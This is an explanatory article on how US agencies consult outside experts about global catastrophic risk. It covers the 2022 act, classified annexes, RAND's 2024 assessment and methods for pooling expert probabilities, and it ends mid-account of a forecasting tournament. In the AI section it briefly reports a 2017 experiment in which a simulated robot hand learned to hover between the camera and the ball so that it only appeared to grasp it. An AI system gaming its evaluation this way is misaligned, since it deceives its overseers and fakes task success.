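# How Governments Consult Outside Experts When Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk

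## How governments ask outsiders about catastrophic risk

Global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that would seriously harm human civilization worldwide, such as a severe pandemic or a nuclear war. Governments assess it to decide what to prevent and what to prepare for. These assessments depend on outside experts, meaning people from universities, companies, research institutes and non-governmental groups whom the government does not employ. Practice varies widely in whom officials ask, how much secret material the experts see and how much of the result the public can read.

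*Title 6* of the U.S. Code, which covers domestic security, defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". It defines existential risk more narrowly, as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A war that wrecked most of the world's economies but left survivors would meet only the first definition. Some academics also count a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse with no recovery, as an existential risk, but the legal definition does not. Congress adopted both definitions in a 2022 act, along with a list of example threats: severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies.

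### Why governments cannot do it alone

Governments cannot estimate the probability of a global catastrophe from thousands of past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Farber (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that the likelihood of catastrophes is often difficult or impossible to quantify because they may be unprecedented, like runaway AI, or extremely rare, like a global pandemic from a novel virus. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) finds little empirical evidence on AI in particular, so experts who state a probability of catastrophe are often giving a best guess. Where past cases cannot settle how likely a catastrophe is, governments have to rely on the judgement of people who understand how it could happen.

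Many of those people work outside government. Engineers at a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, know a new model before any official does. Particle physics is an extreme case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson 2017) cites a claim by CERN, the European laboratory near Geneva, that half the world's particle physicists go there for their research. Governments have their own scientists, and the 2022 act requires the Department of Homeland Security to coordinate its assessment with officials from across the government, including NASA and the Geological Survey. But the U.S. Code also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult regularly with experts on every threat in the list, and to explain in the resulting report what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risk.

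### Ways of asking

Officials have six main ways of getting at this knowledge, and they often combine several.

- A standing advisory committee gives continuity, because the same members return to a subject and learn how the agency works. The cost is that whoever appoints the members shapes the advice. The president picks five of the nine members of the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises on releasing secret records, and congressional leaders pick four, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). Many American committees must also hold open meetings and keep public records under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972.
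- A national academy, a self-governing society of leading scientists, lends scientific standing and some distance from the agency. Its studies are slow, and the agency that pays for one usually has a say in the question.
- A contracted research institute supplies full-time analysts, some of whom can work with secret material. It also depends on the client for further work.
- Individual interviews are quick, and people speak more freely in private. Readers of the final report may never learn whom the officials called or who disagreed.
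- An open call for evidence can reach people whom officials have never heard of, though it favours those with the time and motive to write. Large institutes answer too: RAND's *Terrorism Risk Management* page lists a 2024 comment on draft federal guidance about the misuse of AI models, which asked for more specific recommendations on risk thresholds.
- Testing done jointly with a company gives officials access to a product before its release. The company usually decides how much access, and for how long. An executive order that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 encourages AI developers to grant 30 days of access before release, where earlier drafts had 90, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported.

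### Classification and the classified annex

Classified information is information that an authorised official has marked as secret because its disclosure could damage national security. In the United States, the rules come mainly from the president. The current ones are in *Executive Order 13526*, which Barack Obama signed in 2009. It was still in force in August 2025, when the government body that oversees classification last reported on the system.

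Only the US president, the vice president, agency heads, other officials whom the president names, and those to whom they delegate the power may classify information in the first place. Nineteen agencies reported 1,661 delegations for the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The official must be able to describe how a leak would harm national security. The level is "Confidential" if the leak would cause damage, "Secret" if the damage would be serious, and "Top Secret" if it would be exceptionally grave. The government must also own or control the information, or have had someone produce it, so a professor's independent research cannot be classified merely because it is alarming.

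The order forbids officials to classify information to hide a mistake or spare an agency embarrassment. But they may classify a compilation of public facts if the combination reveals something that the separate facts do not. This matters for risk assessment because officials could classify a list of a country's worst weaknesses even if every item on it was already public.

A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified material. Before seeing any, the holder must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know" for the particular information. An epidemiologist with a clearance for work on pandemics is not therefore entitled to read about missile warning systems. Outside experts can hold clearances, but a clearance does not let them decide what is classified. A contractor who writes something that seems to need protection must send it to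 the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

When Congress orders a report on a sensitive subject, it commonly adds that the report "shall be submitted in unclassified form, but may include a classified annex". The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the bill behind the 2022 act, included this sentence when it was introduced. Under this wording, the agency must produce a main text that contains no classified information, and may attach a secret part open only to people with the right clearance and a need to know. The wording does not specify how much of the substance must be in the main text. Executive Order 13526 similarly instructs officials to use a classified addendum "whenever practicable" if the secret material is a small portion of a document. The sentence in the Senate bill did not reach the final law in its original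 place, and the section of the U.S. Code that requires the catastrophic-risk report has no rule about its form.

### Unclassified does not mean published

The standard sentence governs what an agency gives Congress but doesn't make any of it public. A separate law of December 2022 requires agencies to send many of their mandated reports to the Government Publishing Office (GPO), which posts them online, but the exceptions are broad. *"Access to Congressionally Mandated Reports Act" Implementation Guidance* (Young and Halpern, 2023) lists among them any report that must go to the armed services committee of either chamber. The catastrophic-risk report must go to both committees, so the posting law does not require Homeland Security to publish it, though the department may. Young and Halpern add that the *Congressional Record* does not log reports that agencies send directly to committees,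 so an outsider may not learn that one has arrived.

Agencies send Congress thousands of mandated reports a year, but in 2026 the GPO marked a cumulative total of just over 1,000 online. The law on posting these reports, a note to Title 44 of the U.S. Code, lets agency heads withhold anything exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. It also does not require publication of "any report containing information that is classified" if release could harm national security. The law does not specify whether a report's unclassified main text must still be posted when the report has a classified annex.

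Officials and experts also withhold material that is not a state secret, such as trade secrets, which belong to companies. An AI developer may show officials how it trained a model on condition that they keep the method confidential, and a security clearance doesn't give anyone else the right to see it. Officials may label such material "controlled unclassified information", a category that covers proprietary business interests, privacy and law enforcement. Some statutes also restrict unclassified information on security grounds. Secrecy News' *Protection of Unclassified Security-Related Information (CRS)* pointed to a catalogue of these statutes in 2006.

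Hazardous scientific information, such as a method for making a virus spread more easily, may come from a university laboratory and involve no government secrets. Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying basic research that has no clear relation to national security, so whether such information is published depends largely on the scientists, their funders and the journal editors. Nuclear weapons are the main exception. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) describes how Congress set up a separate regime for nuclear "Restricted Data" in the Atomic Energy Act. Who could fill a gap in a report therefore depends on why the information is missing. A president can declassify a state secret, but a company normally decides whether to release its own, and nobody can recall a dangerous method once a journal has printed it.

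### The argument over split reports

The main argument for an open text with a secret annex is that outsiders can check the reasoning. A dispute over particle colliders shows why this is useful, although it involved no classified annex. Around 1999 some people feared that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York might create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Physicists published calculations that put very low upper bounds on the risk. The physicist Adrian Kent examined them in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* and argued that the bounds were not small at all, given the size of the possible loss and the standards that regulators apply to other public risks. He also objected that theoretical physicists and administrators had set the criteria for going ahead without involving risk professionals or representatives of the public.

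Another reassurance from the same episode proved wrong. Physicists stated in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Johnson recounts that in 2001 two teams of theorists showed that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider, then under construction at CERN, could make one. This correction did not mean the collider was dangerous, and Johnson does not suggest that it did. But it came from people who could read the argument and dispute it without anyone's permission.

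The risk of splitting a report into a public text and a restricted annex is that the decisive evidence may be in the annex. RAND, a research institute that does much work for the American government, published a method for assessing risks to homeland security but put its summary sheets on the threats and hazards in a companion volume that the public cannot obtain. Readers can therefore judge the method but not the information that went into it. In a starker case, the executive branch cleared three of the four parts of the 2002 report by the congressional inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001, but withheld the remaining 28 pages. The public did not see them until 2016, and then only with redactions.

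How much the public loses when material is put in a classified annex depends on the threat. Estimates of asteroid impacts rest on public astronomy, so an annex could hide little of their basis. An estimate of the chance of nuclear war may depend on intelligence about another state's forces, and without it the public text could mislead even if its reasoning is sound. Excessive secrecy makes this worse. The Information Security Oversight Office writes of "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification", and in 2024 it found faults in all but one of the nine agency classification guides it examined. The use of an annex is therefore weak evidence that its contents needed to be secret. The public text is much more useful if it at least marks which conclusions rest on classified material.

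### Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a financial, institutional or career stake that could sway an adviser's judgement, though it does not prove that the advice is wrong. Financial stakes are the most familiar. An AI company that helps to test its own model stands to lose sales if the result delays the release, and an academic adviser may hold shares in the company or take its consulting fees. Disclosing these stakes helps because readers can then allow for them.

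Dependence on the sponsor is harder to see, since the adviser may have no stake in the risk itself. In its catastrophic-risk assessment, RAND (2024) explains that it does research for Homeland Security as a set of discrete tasks, "by mutual consent" with the department, and that the results do not necessarily reflect official opinion. This arrangement protects the analysts' right to reach their own findings, but the client still influences which questions they study, and an institute that wants more work has a reason to avoid embarrassing the client.

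Another difficulty is that the people best able to assess an experiment may be the ones who want to run it. Johnson reports that all five members of CERN's safety group for the Large Hadron Collider were physicists in CERN's own theory division. His earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), notes that three of the four people who wrote one safety paper on the Brookhaven machine were planning experiments there. The judge Richard Posner raised the same worry about Brookhaven's review committee. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008) reports his objection and replies, from a physicist's point of view, that a fair report was likely because physicists relish finding errors in each other's work. The failed assurance of 1999 gives that reply some support, since other physicists did find the error, but they took two years, and a government may have to decide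 sooner. As a remedy, the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero had proposed in 2000 that a "blue team" assess the experiment objectively while a "red team" tries to prove it dangerous.

Finally, a clearance or a contract may require an adviser to keep silent. An expert who has read a classified annex and thinks the public text is misleading cannot explain why without risking prosecution or the loss of the clearance and any future work that requires it. Companies can impose similar terms on outside testers. Even an official inquiry may be unable to get its own records released. In 2026, the Public Interest Declassification Board complained that interview transcripts and an intelligence summary from the 9/11 Commission, the independent body that investigated the attacks, remained classified against the commission's stated wishes.

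### Five questions for any consultation

The same five questions apply to a secret panel, a public call for evidence or a test in a company's laboratory.

1. Who chose the experts, and did anyone with a stake in the outcome have a hand in it?
2. What did officials ask them? A request for a probability and a request for policy advice produce different documents.
3. What could they see, and did secrecy law, a company or the fear of spreading dangerous knowledge set the limit?
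4. What did the government publish, and can a reader follow the reasoning from it?
5. Who had to answer them? Some experts report to an official with a legal duty to reply, and others send their findings to an office that may ignore them.

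## The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act and the RAND assessment

The American definitions of global catastrophic and existential risk come from the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. The act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress on how likely such events are and what harm they would do. Two senators, the Republican Rob Portman and the Democrat Gary Peters, introduced it as a separate bill in June 2022, and Congress passed it that December as part of the annual law authorising military spending. The enacted version omitted two clauses from the original bill, one specifying which kinds of outsiders the government had to consult and one requiring the main report to be unclassified.

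### How the text changed

The bill that the U.S. Senate received on 23 June required the President to assess global catastrophic risk in a report, with support from a new committee of senior officials. The President had to consult regularly with experts on catastrophic risk, "including from non-governmental, academic, and private sector institutions". The bill also required a second report on whether the government's plans to keep operating were adequate for the catastrophes in the first. Both reports had to be unclassified but could include a classified annex.

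The Senate's homeland security committee approved a revised version on 3 August. According to the committee's report, the revision incorporated technical drafting advice from agencies, added members to the interagency committee and changed the reporting requirements. The revised bill, as printed by the Senate, kept both clauses and would require the President to repeat the report every ten years rather than produce it once.

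On 11 October Peters and Portman offered the measure as an amendment to the defence bill, and the text in the Congressional Record (2022) differs considerably from the August version. It moves the duty from the President to the Secretary of Homeland Security and no longer lists the Director of National Intelligence or the head of the National Intelligence Council among the officials involved. It also drops the interagency committee, the report on keeping the government running, and the sentence about an unclassified report with a classified annex. The amendment still names non-governmental, academic and private-sector institutions, but Congress removed those words before enactment on 23 December.

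None of these documents gives a reason for either deletion. The committee's report explains only the August version, which still had both clauses. The Senate printed the report and the August text on 13 December, so a reader going by the dates alone would wrongly conclude that both clauses lasted until ten days before enactment.

| Provision | Bill, June | Committee version, August | Amendment, October | Law, December |
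|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | President | President | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary, in coordination with the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) |
| Who receives it | Congress | Congress | Congress | Four named committees |
| How often | Once | Every ten years | Every ten years | Every ten years |
| Experts to consult | Include non-governmental, academic and private-sector institutions | Same | Same | Experts on six named subjects |
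| Form of the report | Unclassified, classified annex optional | Same | No rule | No rule |
| Review of intelligence collection and early warning | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Forecast of rising or falling risk | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years | 10 years |

The consultation clause in the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to consult experts on each of the six kinds of threat that the act gives as examples. The Secretary could do this without asking anyone outside the government, for instance by consulting a volcanologist at the Geological Survey about supervolcanoes. The bill's wording ruled that out. But the law is stricter than the bill in requiring expertise on each subject, because a few generalists who study catastrophic risk could have satisfied the bill.

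The law does not specify the report's form, so the Secretary may make it wholly public, wholly classified or a mix of the two, within the ordinary limits on classification. The bill would have guaranteed Congress a main text that staff without clearances could read. But the law also requires less from the intelligence agencies than the bill would have, so the report needs less classified material.

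### What the report must contain

The law's most ambitious demand is for "expert estimates of cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk" over the next 30 years, with separate estimates for likelihood and consequences. Cumulative here means the threats taken together. Each report must also include:

- analyses of the most worrying individual threats, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences "where reasonably feasible and credible";
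- a comprehensive list of possible threats, however unlikely;
- technical assessments, with explanations that a lay reader can follow;
- an account of what limits the Secretary's ability to assess the risk, and of how research, resources or legal powers could help;
- a forecast, in words and in numbers, of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly within ten years;
- proposals for assessing the risk continuously, and recommendations for legislation where appropriate.

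The Secretary and the head of FEMA must coordinate the work with senior officials from the departments of State, Justice, Energy, Health and Human Services, Commerce, the Interior, the Treasury, Defense and Transportation. The list also includes the White House offices for national security and science, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA, the National Science Foundation, the Agency for International Development and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In several cases the law names the relevant specialist, such as the under secretary for nuclear security at Energy. Every draft up to October included the chair of the Federal Reserve, but the law does not.

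Besides the assessment, the act requires Homeland Security to add an annex, or extra chapter, to each of the federal government's interagency emergency plans. Each annex must contain a strategy for meeting the basic needs of civilians after a catastrophe. The October draft required planners to assume that infrastructure had failed at several levels, that state and local governments were largely inoperable and that the armed forces could not give significant help. The department must then run an exercise to test the strategy.

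### The contract with RAND

Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate and FEMA gave the assessment to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center. RAND runs the Center as a federally funded research centre, meaning a privately run institute that works for a government department under a long-term contract. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024) presents the results. Twelve of its 19 authors worked on the individual hazards: three on supervolcanoes, two each on AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and one on asteroids and comets.

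The team mainly "reviewed and synthesized unclassified, nonsensitive literature", which it found through keyword searches of databases such as Web of Science and Scopus. "Nonsensitive" presumably also excludes material that agencies restrict without classifying it. This approach made the report easy to publish in full and lets anyone with a good library retrace its arguments. But it also meant that the report could not use secret intelligence about Russian or Chinese forces in its nuclear chapter, or developers' unpublished test results in its AI chapter.

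In its acknowledgements, RAND names five people who advised on analysing and managing global risks: Alfred Bender and Mark Fleming of Homeland Security, Stuart Evenhaugen of Health and Human Services, Jason Matheny of RAND, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar with posts at Harvard and Homeland Security. It also names seven officials from the two client bodies, who advised on how to answer the government's most pressing questions. Most of the named advisers worked for the government or for RAND. RAND credits nobody as a specialist in volcanoes, pandemics or AI and lists nobody as coming from an AI company, though it also thanks "many others unnamed". The Act requires the Secretary, not RAND, to consult experts on each subject, and the Secretary may have done so in other ways.

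Debra Knopman and Baruch Fischhoff peer-reviewed the report before publication. Fischhoff is a leading researcher on how people perceive risk, and the report's framework draws on several papers he co-wrote. This qualified him to judge the framework but also gave him some intellectual stake in it. RAND has a financial stake in one of the recommendations, a larger programme of federally funded research on catastrophic risk, because it is paid to do such research. However, the act calls for the assessment to address how future research could overcome its limits, so RAND could hardly have avoided the subject.

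### What RAND found

Willis and colleagues concluded that global catastrophic risk has been increasing in recent years and will probably keep increasing over the next decade. They attributed the increase to human activity. The risk from volcanoes and space is steady or falling, while the risk from the other four hazards appears to be growing.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
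| Supervolcanoes | 6.7 in 100,000 a year, or about one supereruption every 15,000 years | Clear evidence that supereruptions happen; weaker on when, where and with what global effects |
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 30 metres wide every 100 years or so, 300 metres every 100,000 years, 3 kilometres every 10 million years | Geological record of past impacts and telescope observations |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to more than 80% during the 21st century | Direct effects well understood; indirect effects less predictable |
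| Climate change | Warming of 2°C likely, but not catastrophic globally; more than 4°C less than 1% | Firm temperature predictions for the near term, less certain for later decades; tipping points uncertain |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered germs |
| AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling |

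RAND considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. An event that killed relatively few people but brought civil society to a halt could therefore count as a catastrophe. One of RAND's several measures was a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, taken from a paper for the United Nations. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 would exceed that threshold.

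**Supervolcanoes.** Estimates of how often supereruptions happen have changed greatly. A supereruption leaves at least 1,000 cubic kilometres of volcanic deposits, and the latest one known from the rock record happened in New Zealand about 26,500 years ago. Researchers estimate the rate from these deposits, but many have eroded away or have not been found. As they got better at accounting for the missing deposits, the estimated gap between supereruptions fell from as much as 714,000 years to about 17,000, with a margin of error from 5,200 to 48,000. A different method, which matches sulphur layers in ice from Greenland and Antarctica, gives 14,300 years. The close agreement between the two methods is a good reason to trust a figure near 15,000 years.

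The death toll is much less certain. RAND estimates that hundreds of millions to billions of people would die, mainly because sulphur particles high in the atmosphere would cool the climate and ruin harvests. RAND has low confidence in this range because little peer-reviewed work supports it. Most of the available estimates are speculative, and some come from remarks by scientists on news websites.

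**Asteroids and comets.** The long-run average probably overstates the danger from asteroids over the next few decades. Astronomers have found most of the asteroids wider than a kilometre that could strike the Earth, and none threatens it for a century or more. Comets make up less than 1% of the impact risk, but their orbits make them harder to spot in time. Smaller asteroids are a national rather than a global danger. One about 60 metres wide that hit near a medium-sized American city would probably kill tens of thousands of people.

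RAND expects a large nuclear war to kill hundreds of millions of people directly and possibly billions indirectly, but thinks that present arsenals are unlikely to cause human extinction. Its argument depends on how much soot from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight, an effect known as nuclear winter. RAND considers an attack with 50 bombs of 15 kilotons each on every city of at least 10 million people. On the worst assumptions, the fires would put less than 165 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, compared with between 750 million and 2.5 billion tonnes from the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. If only 6% of the soot reached the stratosphere, as one modelling study suggests, the total would be under 10 million tonnes. This range also reflects how much scientists disagree about the climatic effects of smaller wars.

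Human behaviour is making pandemics more likely, for example through easier travel and closer contact with animals that carry disease, but better medicine could make them less severe. The evidence is weakest on engineered germs and laboratory accidents, where secrecy and the danger of publishing methods also matter most. RAND notes that current policies put the world on course for 2 to 3°C of warming by 2100. It considers the worst climate outcomes either unlikely on present evidence or too uncertain to judge, because one failure could set off others that existing studies do not capture.

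RAND treats AI mainly as an amplifier of other dangers, because software cannot itself explode or infect people. A malicious person could use AI to design a pathogen, for example, or AI could steer critical systems in ways that conflict with human goals. The chapter draws on small, concrete failures, such as a 2017 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball and rewarded it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. Such cases show that a system can satisfy a measure of success without doing the task, but they give no basis for estimating the probability of catastrophe. RAND lists a pause in AI development until safety protocols exist as a possible precaution, but it offers no response or recovery measures for AI, on the ground that the pathways and outcomes are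 too uncertain.

### RAND's case against leading with probabilities

RAND says it did not make probabilities its main product because the evidence for many of them is thin. AI is new, supereruptions are rare, and scientists poorly understand the processes behind extreme climate change. Structured expert elicitation, a formal procedure for collecting and combining experts' probability judgements, can sometimes compensate for thin evidence. But RAND expected elicitation to fall short for very new or poorly understood risks, and would have had low confidence in an estimate from any source.

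RAND also objected to using probabilities to compare the hazards. Analysts often multiply the probability of each risk by its consequences and rank the results. For the six hazards, that would treat a rate from ice cores and a guess about political leaders' decisions as the same kind of number. RAND wrote that relying on probabilities for the comparison "would submerge more information than it would reveal". It instead asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. This approach separates the well-understood steps in a chain of events from the poorly understood ones and shows planners where they could intervene.

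These are good reasons to be careful with numbers, and they are consistent with part of the statute. The law calls for estimates on individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", and RAND could reasonably judge that no credible figure for AI existed. It also calls for an account of the assessment's limits, which RAND's explanation provides.

But the clause on cumulative risk over 30 years does not include the phrase about feasibility. It requires expert estimates. The activities RAND lists as its work under the act include neither a cumulative estimate nor a comprehensive list of threats, since RAND confined itself to six hazards and, among emerging technologies, to AI and synthetic biology. The legal duty belongs to the Secretary, so these gaps do not put RAND in breach, but the Secretary could not meet all of the statute's requirements by forwarding RAND's report to Congress.

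RAND also applies its objection to low-confidence numbers inconsistently. It published a death toll for a supereruption with a "low" confidence rating beside it, and could have done the same with probabilities. Its best defence is that a death toll can at least start from known facts about ash, sulphur and farming, while a probability of AI catastrophe has no comparable starting point. Officials might also quote a single cumulative percentage and forget the warnings around it.

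### A 30-year estimate worked through

The calculation the law requires is easy when the yearly rate is known. If an event has the same chance *r* of happening each year, the chance of at least one in *t* years is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*t*. For supereruptions, *r* is 0.000067 and *t* is 30, which gives about 0.2%. An asteroid strike that comes once in 10 million years has a chance of about 0.0003% over the same period.

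RAND reports estimates of the chance of nuclear war that range from almost zero to more than 80% in a century. If the chance is 80% over 100 years and the risk is constant, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 30 years is 0.2 raised to the power 0.3, or about 62%, which leaves about a 38% chance of war. If the 80% covers only the 76 years that remained of the century in 2024, the 30-year chance of war rises to about 47%. The mathematician Martin Hellman estimated the risk at about 1% a year, which comes to 26% over 30 years. His range of 0.3% to 3% a year is equivalent to 9% to 60% over the same period.

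The assumption of a constant rate fits volcanic eruptions better than it fits the actions of governments. RAND points out that human decisions can rapidly change the risk of nuclear war, so a 30-year estimate averages over crises and calm periods that nobody can foresee.

These are also estimates of the probability of nuclear war, and not every nuclear war would be a global catastrophe. RAND notes that a war in space, or one confined to a small theatre, might directly kill few people or none. If only half of the possible wars were global catastrophes, the 38% would fall to roughly 20%. The right fraction is disputed, because in some models even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the whole planet enough to damage harvests.

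If the threats are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is one minus the product of the chances that each does not. For supereruptions, large asteroids and nuclear war, the total is about 38% using the 80% estimate for nuclear war and about 0.2% using the lowest nuclear estimates. The supereruption estimate, which is among the best supported, hardly affects the higher total. Neither total includes pandemics, climate change or AI. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because RAND describes AI as making other catastrophes more likely.

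This supports RAND's view that a single number would convey little. A range could still be useful to Congress, because it would show that most of the uncertainty comes from human decisions. RAND also had some estimates for nearly the right period. It reprints forecasts of nuclear catastrophe by 2050 from a Forecasting Research Institute study. Specialists put the probability at 3.4%, and people with strong forecasting records put it at 0.83%. These estimates are far apart, but much closer than "negligible" and 80%.

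### Earlier risk assessments at Homeland Security

The department had struggled with similar problems before. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which carried out studies for the national academies, reviewed the department's approach to risk analysis. It found that, apart from work on natural disasters, none of the department's methods was yet good enough to support decisions, because nobody had tested their validity and reliability. It also recommended more peer review by outside experts.

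The Strategic National Risk Assessment of 2011 compared natural disasters, accidents and attacks by their likelihood and consequences. The department published a short unclassified summary showing which kinds of event officials had considered, but kept the full results classified, so readers could not check the comparison.

RAND's method report for the department followed in 2018. Its first author, Henry Willis, also led the 2024 assessment. The companion volume to the 2018 report, which contains the summary sheets on each hazard, is not available to the public. The 2024 report's chapters on all six hazards are public, partly because the report used only public literature. It offered no common numerical scale for ranking the hazards.

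These earlier exercises were also narrower in scope, since they dealt with harm to the United States. FEMA's national review of threats and hazards likewise sets thresholds for deaths, economic loss and psychological effects within the country. The 2022 act directed the department to consider harm to civilization as a whole.

### After the RAND report

The first report to Congress was due on 23 December 2023. RAND published its assessment in 2024 and described it as useful for "informing FEMA's response" to the act. The assessment is therefore an input to the statutory report, and its publication does not show that the Secretary sent a report to the four committees, that the department added the annexes to its emergency plans or that the exercise took place. The report goes straight to the committees, so an outsider might not learn of a submission.

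The second report is due by December 2033. A ten-year interval suits supervolcanoes, since the chance of an eruption will hardly change in that time. It also suits asteroids fairly well, because NASA and other agencies track them continuously regardless of the act. But it is very long for AI. RAND's examples of large language models include GPT-4 and PaLM, which their developers have since replaced with far more capable systems, and RAND expected the risk to grow throughout the decade as AI became more capable and more widely used.

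The shorter forecast in the final law makes the first report's treatment of AI more important. Every draft up to October required a forecast of whether risk would rise or fall over 30 years, long enough to overlap with the next two reports. The enacted version requires a ten-year forecast, which ends around when the next report is due. If the first report has no usable forecast for AI, the act does not require another until 2033. The Secretary may report sooner and must propose ways to assess the risk continuously, but the act sets no deadline for carrying out those proposals.

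## Asking experts for probabilities of catastrophe

Because there is little evidence for many probabilities of catastrophe, RAND did not centre its assessment on them. But the 2022 act called for expert estimates, and for some threats these are the only estimates that exist. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2024) reviewed 66 sources on the likelihood of various catastrophes. In 45% of them, including every source on AI, the estimate rested at least partly on someone's opinion rather than on data, a model or a formal argument.

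### From a panel to a number

A structured elicitation of expert opinion usually has six steps.

1. The organisers choose a panel that covers the knowledge the question needs. For an engineered pandemic they might want virologists, doctors who have managed outbreaks and people who study terrorist groups.
2. They define the event, with a threshold and a deadline. "A catastrophic pandemic" could become "an infectious disease that kills a billion people before 2050". Without this, experts who have different events in mind may seem to disagree when they do not.
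3. Each expert makes an estimate in private, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person in the room.
4. The experts exchange reasons. One may know of a safeguard or a near miss that the others have overlooked.
5. They revise their estimates, again in private.
6. The organisers combine the final estimates by a rule, which they should choose before they see the answers.

RAND developed the best-known method for collecting experts' estimates, the Delphi technique, in the 1950s. A facilitator gathers the experts' answers and reasons and sends the panel an anonymous summary. Anyone whose answer is far from the rest must justify it. The panel then answers again, for two or more rounds, and ideally moves towards agreement. A newer procedure called IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) does not aim for consensus. Participants debate their probabilities directly, then submit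 final estimates anonymously for the organisers to combine.

Anonymity in the Delphi method protects junior experts from senior ones, but the pressure to agree can make a panel look more certain than its members are. Beard and colleagues warn that open discussion can instead push people towards the most extreme views expressed once they start to identify with opposing camps.

The interviewer can also change the answers. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risk, asked specialists in infectious disease whether a natural disease could kill a billion people, and they tended to say it could never happen. He then asked for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Afterwards, only one expert still called it impossible, on the grounds that public health authorities would always respond well enough. Manheim's questions may have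 corrected a blind spot, or they may have been leading, and it is impossible to tell which from the estimates alone. None of the experts would let him quote them, because they thought that even discussing such events could damage their reputations.

### How the combination rule changes the answer

Suppose five experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The mean is 5.4%, and the median, or middle value, is 1%. A third way to combine the estimates is the geometric mean of odds. This method converts each probability to odds by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it does not, so 20% becomes 0.25. Multiplying the five odds and taking the fifth root gives about 0.0168, which converts back to a probability of about 1.7%.

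| Rule | All five experts | Without the expert who says 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 0.85% |
| Median | 1% | 1% |

Switching from the mean to the median cuts the panel's combined estimate by a factor of more than five, while dropping the most worried expert cuts the mean by a factor of three. An official who checks only the panel's membership could therefore overlook the choice between mean and median, which affects the result more.

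Each rule depends on an assumption about why the experts disagree. If exactly one of the five is right and nobody knows which, the mean is the correct probability. The mean suits a planner who is afraid of ignoring a lone pessimist, but that pessimist's estimate accounts for four of the 5.4 percentage points. The median would stay at 1% even if the highest estimate rose from 20% to 90%, so it limits the influence of cranks, but also of people who know something the others don't. The geometric mean of odds gives about equal weight to an estimate ten times higher than the rest and one ten times lower. It can't be used if any expert answers zero, because the whole product is then zero.

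Medians can also give inconsistent results when a risk is split into steps. Suppose three experts put the chance that someone builds a dangerous technology at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it then causes a catastrophe at 1%, 50% and 90%. The median for each step is 50%, and multiplying the two medians gives 25%. Multiplying each expert's own two answers gives overall estimates of 0.9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. A government could therefore get 25% or 9% from the same three people, depending on whether it asked about each step or about the overall risk.

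Organisers can also give some experts more weight. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method in which experts first answer test questions with known answers, and those who do well get more weight. Beard and colleagues report that this has outperformed simple averaging in several studies, but they doubt that it suits existential risk, because no test questions exist about events that have never happened. Skill at predicting next year's AI systems may be a poor guide to skill at predicting the end of the century.

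*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* argues against using any rule to pool experts' single best guesses of quantities such as a death toll. In the cases it considers, larger and more diverse panels made pooled guesses worse. Such panels helped when each expert gave a probability distribution, showing how likely each possible value was.

### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was the largest test of whether debate can bring experts closer to agreement on these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The participants worked alone and in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the winner, so the organisers gave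 bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting what other participants would say.

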